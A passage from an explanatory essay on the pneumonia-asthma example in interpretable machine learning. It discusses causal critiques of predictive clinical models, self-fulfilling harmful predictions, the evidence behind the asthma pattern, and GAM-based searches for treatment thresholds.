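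### What does "interpretable" have to mean?

Lipton thought both camps were arguing without having settled what they meant. His title comes from an imaginary researcher who insists that doctors will not accept a neural network's diagnosis without an explanation. He complained that researchers often repeat versions of this claim but seldom ask doctors what they want to know. Caruana moderated another panel at the symposium, which included Lipton (NIPS, *Panel discussion with Hanna Wallach, Kiri Wagstaff, Suchi Saria, Bolei Zhou*, 2017).

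Lipton's example is a linear model, a type that includes logistic regression. Such a model is interpretable in the sense that it is simple, but it doesn't show what in the world makes its predictions accurate, or which correlations are essential and which are accidental. Lipton wrote that human decision-makers are nearly the opposite, since they can often describe the events behind a decision but their brains are far from simple.

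The pneumonia work supports his point. Anyone could see the negative weight for asthma in the team's logistic regression model, but the weight didn't indicate that treatment might be the reason for it. Caruana's argument therefore requires interpretability only in the sense that a specialist can see and change how much each input contributes. The model doesn't have to show why patients die.

In a passage quoted in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), Lipton also wrote that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between a model's performance on test data and the real consequences of using it. The pneumonia project had a severe mismatch. A program that sorts ripe fruit from unripe, an example from Lipton's symposium paper, may have hardly any, and its developers can check at little expense by trying it on more fruit. The motion was too broad if it covered both. LeCun's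 position is sound where people can safely test a model under the conditions in which they will use it, but they could not do that in Caruana's pneumonia example.

In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview that covers AI for science, LeCun still holds that a predictive model can be useful without explaining anything. But he also wants models that predict the result of a proposed action from the current state of the world, and he mentions treating patients as one application. A pneumonia model of that kind would come closer to answering the hospital's question, because it would give one risk for an asthmatic in intensive care and another for the same patient at home.

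## What have critics and later users made of the example?

The pneumonia project needed to predict what would happen if doctors changed a patient's care, and critics point out that none of its models did this. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute the asthma problem to this gap. They argue that the asthma pattern correctly described survival under usual hospital care, and that the mistake was using it to decide who could go home. That decision raises a causal question, which a purely predictive model is not designed to answer.

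The objection applies to all 56 terms of the GA2M, including those that look medically sensible, because everyone in the 14,199 records was in hospital and every term therefore describes people under hospital care. If a hospital sent home every patient with a predicted risk below 1%, and asthma cut the odds of death by 20%, as Lengerich and colleagues estimate, the asthma term would send home any asthmatic whose other findings put the risk below about 1.25%. Setting the term to zero would keep the asthmatics between 1% and 1.25% in hospital. Those below 1% would still go home, although the records contain no asthmatics who were sent home instead of being admitted.

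The error can also be in the opposite direction. Caruana and colleagues note that hospitals are dangerous, particularly for people with weak immune systems, and that low-risk patients are safer at home. A model trained on inpatients would overstate the risk of going home for these patients, and nothing in its graphs would look odd.

The timing of the inputs is also a problem. Cooper and colleagues used each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital. Some of those measurements came after the decision to admit, and treatment may already have affected them.

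Lasko and colleagues accept that the readable model was valuable because it exposed the asthma problem, but they criticise Caruana's group for proposing to change the asthma weight by hand instead of pointing out that the project's main assumption had failed. The criticism is partly fair. Caruana's group understood where the pattern came from, since they wrote that asthmatics face much higher risk without hospital care. But they described the edit as a repair, and it leaves the mismatch in the other 55 terms.

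### Accurate models that do harm

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove for a simple case, in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, that acting on a highly accurate model does not necessarily help patients. They consider one treatment and one yes-or-no fact about each patient. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everybody or nobody. Afterwards, doctors treat only patients whose predicted probability of some outcome is above a threshold. They call the model harmful if a group of patients does worse under the new rule, and self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it.

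A model can predict accurately and still harm patients. In one example, a cancer centre wants to give less radiotherapy to dying patients, so it reserves the treatment for those a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, but radiotherapy helps them more. The centre therefore withholds treatment from the people who would benefit, they die sooner, and the model's predictions of early death appear more accurate.

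In the pneumonia case, by contrast, the hospitals had treated everyone and would use the model to withdraw treatment from patients with a low predicted risk of death. Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that harm from this kind of use appears as a fall in the model's AUC. The invented death rates from earlier illustrate this with 1,000 patients, 100 of them with asthma, and a model whose only input is asthma. With hospital care, 8 asthmatics and 99 other patients die, and the model has an AUC of 0.51. If the hospital sends the asthmatics home, 20 of them die and the AUC drops to 0.46, which is worse than guessing.

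The warning would be much weaker in a model with 45 other inputs, and it is also ambiguous. If doctors had previously treated nobody, and a model led them to treat high-risk patients successfully, its AUC would fall because the treatment worked. A hospital that monitors only accuracy could therefore withdraw a helpful model or keep a harmful one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model's predicted risks match the actual rates both before and after doctors start using it, it is useless for their decisions, because the match means that nothing changed.

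### What could supply the missing answer

The most direct remedy is to predict the outcome under a stated treatment. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues planned to do this using another research project's records of pneumonia patients, some treated at home and others in hospital. Their models' predictions would depend on where the patient was treated. This approach requires similar patients in both places, and records that include whatever led doctors to admit one patient and send another home.

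The 2005 study of "dire outcomes" used those records but did not carry out the plan. Its best network learned to predict the place of treatment as one of its extra tasks rather than taking it as an input, so a doctor could not switch it from "hospital" to "home" to compare the two risks.

Cooper and colleagues report in that study that, of the test patients the network classed as suitable for home treatment, doctors had chosen home for 262 and hospital for 132. Two of the first group (0.8%) had a dire outcome, compared with three of the second (2.3%), despite their hospital care. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but it is what one would expect if the doctors had noticed signs of danger that the network missed.

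Another possible remedy is to change the outcome being predicted, which the 2005 study partly did. An asthmatic who survived respiratory failure because of intensive care counted as a dire outcome, so that survival no longer made asthma look safe. Of the 79 dire outcomes in the test group, 27 were counted only because of admission to intensive care. However, an admission counted only if the reason was respiratory failure, respiratory or cardiac arrest, or shock. If doctors put an asthmatic in intensive care as a precaution and the patient never got worse, the data would still show a low-risk patient. Cooper and colleagues widened the outcome because doctors worry about more than death, and did not present the change as a way to correct for treatment effects.

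A trial can avoid most of these assumptions. In 1997 the team suggested showing a model's predictions to randomly chosen doctors and comparing their patients' health and rate of home treatment with those of other doctors' patients. The 2005 paper cites a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients in which doctors who could see the output of a mortality model used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. This is good evidence that such a model can be safe when doctors may overrule it, but it doesn't show what would happen to asthmatics if doctors always followed the model.

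Caruana answers the causal objection by saying that people have to read a model to decide whether it suits its purpose. Reading a model can also identify which patients break an assumption, which the formal remedies cannot do alone. Cooper and colleagues had stated their assumption about home treatment in print, but only in general terms that did not identify those patients. The asthma rule pointed to one group, and the graphs later pointed to people with chest pain and chronic lung disease. A researcher could then collect data on how doctors treat those groups.

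### How good is the evidence about asthma?

The 2025 analysis by Lengerich and colleagues provides the best support for the inference that the 1990s network learned the asthma pattern. They trained GAMs on the pneumonia records and found them about as accurate as neural networks and XGBoost. In these models, asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, chronic lung disease by 18%, and a history of chest pain by more than 30%. They report that these effects do not depend on the type of model or the training algorithm, which makes it very likely that an accurate network would learn them too.

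In an additive model, a patient with all three conditions would have less than half the usual odds of death, which lowers the predicted risk for an otherwise average patient from about 11% to about 5%.

The 2025 analysis, however, uses the same patients as the 1997 and 2015 studies, so it is not an independent replication. Its result rules out a quirk of one algorithm, but the finding could still come from a quirk in these patients' records.

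Some of the negative asthma term in the 2015 model may offset the effect of another input. The 46 variables include a count of ten long-term diseases, one of which is asthma, so a patient with asthma also gets a higher disease count, which tends to raise the predicted risk. The rule that Caruana remembers is helpful here because its only condition is asthma, so it compares death rates directly without involving the count. Publishing the unadjusted death rates for patients with and without asthma would settle the matter.

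Even if the effect is real, nobody can test the doctors' explanation directly on these records, because the 46 variables do not include intensive care, the speed of treatment or medicines. In at least one other possible explanation, doctors admit asthmatics who are only mildly ill, which would produce the same pattern without any benefit from better treatment.

An invented example shows how admission decisions could make asthmatics look safer. In it, asthma has no effect on survival, and 2% of mild cases and 20% of severe cases die in hospital. Among 200 people without asthma, half of them mild cases, doctors admit all the severe cases and half the mild ones. Of the 150 patients admitted, 21 die, or 14%. Among 200 asthmatics with the same mix, cautious doctors admit everyone, and 22 die, or 11%. The asthmatics' death rate is lower only because more of their mild cases got into the records.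 The GA2M adjusts for recorded signs of severity, so this explanation works only if patients differed in severity in ways the 46 variables don't capture.

The lesson of the example depends on why the asthmatics died less often. If intensive care saved them, sending them home could kill many of them. If doctors were admitting asthmatics with milder pneumonia, following the model would do much less harm, though the two explanations could both be true.

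Other explanations are possible. The 1997 study selected patients by diagnosis code and treated a positive chest X-ray as an input, not a requirement, so some asthmatics may have had an asthma attack that a hospital recorded as pneumonia. Corticosteroids, a common asthma treatment, might also have affected outcomes. The smaller dataset used in 2005 would be better for checking these explanations, because all its patients had X-ray evidence of pneumonia and it recorded corticosteroid use and past intensive care for asthma.

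Caruana suggests that the effect of chest pain, the largest of the three, arises because people with a history of chest pain and heart disease are already in touch with doctors and get care sooner. But Cooper and colleagues call the same variable "pleuritic chest pain", meaning sharp pain on breathing, which is often a symptom of the pneumonia itself. The database also records a finding as absent when the medical notes do not mention it. Very ill or confused patients may be unable to report pain, so a recorded "yes" could partly identify people who were well enough to talk. The 2015 and 2025 papers both call the variable a history of chest pain, which makes this alternative explanation hard to spot.

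### How the story changes in the retelling

Lasko and colleagues complain that later writers, relying only on the 2015 paper, blamed machine learning for picking up subtle patterns without the necessary context. Those writers missed the assumption the original researchers had openly stated. But Lasko and colleagues also alter the story. They attribute the asthma problem to the 1997 model, although the graph comes from the 2015 GA2M. Like the 2015 paper, they also omit the doctors' hedges about intensive care.

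Caruana's summaries have also changed. According to the abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, a talk he gave at NIPS a year before the debate, surprising patterns in the data had stopped complex models from being deployed. According to the 2015 paper, the obstacle was the fear of further patterns that nobody could see.

By August 2017, Caruana was using the story to support a general rule that a model is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it. He applied the rule even to an imagined model trained on a million patients, with thousands of excellent inputs and an AUC of 0.95 (Caruana 2017). The result from van Amsterdam and colleagues supports his view that a high AUC does not make a model safe, but it gives just as little reason to trust a model on the grounds that an expert has read it. General readers have met the story through Cliff Kuang's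 2017 article in the *New York Times Magazine* and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*.

### Using the pattern to question medical practice

Researchers who find that a dangerous condition seems to protect patients now often suspect that treatment explains the result. In *Risk Stratification for In-Hospital Mortality in Alzheimer’s Disease*, a regression links anaemia, difficulty swallowing and even admission to intensive care to lower odds of death. The paper attributes this to closer monitoring and extra precautions, and also warns that hospitals may record these conditions differently.

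Lengerich and colleagues go further and use such patterns to look for flaws in medical practice. They consider a measurement, such as a blood test, whose high values are dangerous. Doctors often begin treatment at a round number. If that number is too high, patients just below it miss treatment that would help them, while those above it are treated and do better. Death rates will then rise towards the threshold and drop after it, even though the underlying disease is more severe at higher values.

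They wrote software to search GAM curves for these shapes. One test checks whether a sudden jump fits the outcomes better than a straight line across the same range, and another looks for places where a rising curve turns downwards. They ran the software on three sets of intensive care records from one hospital, which together span about three decades. The newest set includes 76,540 hospital stays.

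Creatinine is a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In the newest records, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels, from 3 to 5 mg/dL, and lower at severe levels. The use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from the care given to the severe cases. The evidence is better than for asthma because these records include the treatments. But people on long-term dialysis can be stable with very high creatinine, so the moderate and severe groups may differ in more than their care. Lengerich and colleagues call for prospective studies to establish what causes the pattern.

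Some patterns changed as medicine changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother over the decades, while the drop at high creatinine grew stronger. An asthma term learned from patients treated in 1987 and 1988 could therefore be wrong today even for an insurer, who only wants to predict deaths under current care.

The automated search would not have found the asthma problem. Asthma is either present or absent, so its graph has no curve that could show a jump or a peak, and recognizing that the negative value is suspicious takes medical knowledge. In 2023 Lengerich, Caruana and others proposed getting some of that knowledge from large language models, which can examine a GAM's graphs one at a time and flag effects that contradict what is known about a disease. The asthma term is a poor test of this method because Caruana's story may be in a language model's training data. A fairer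 test would use records with anomalies that nobody has published.
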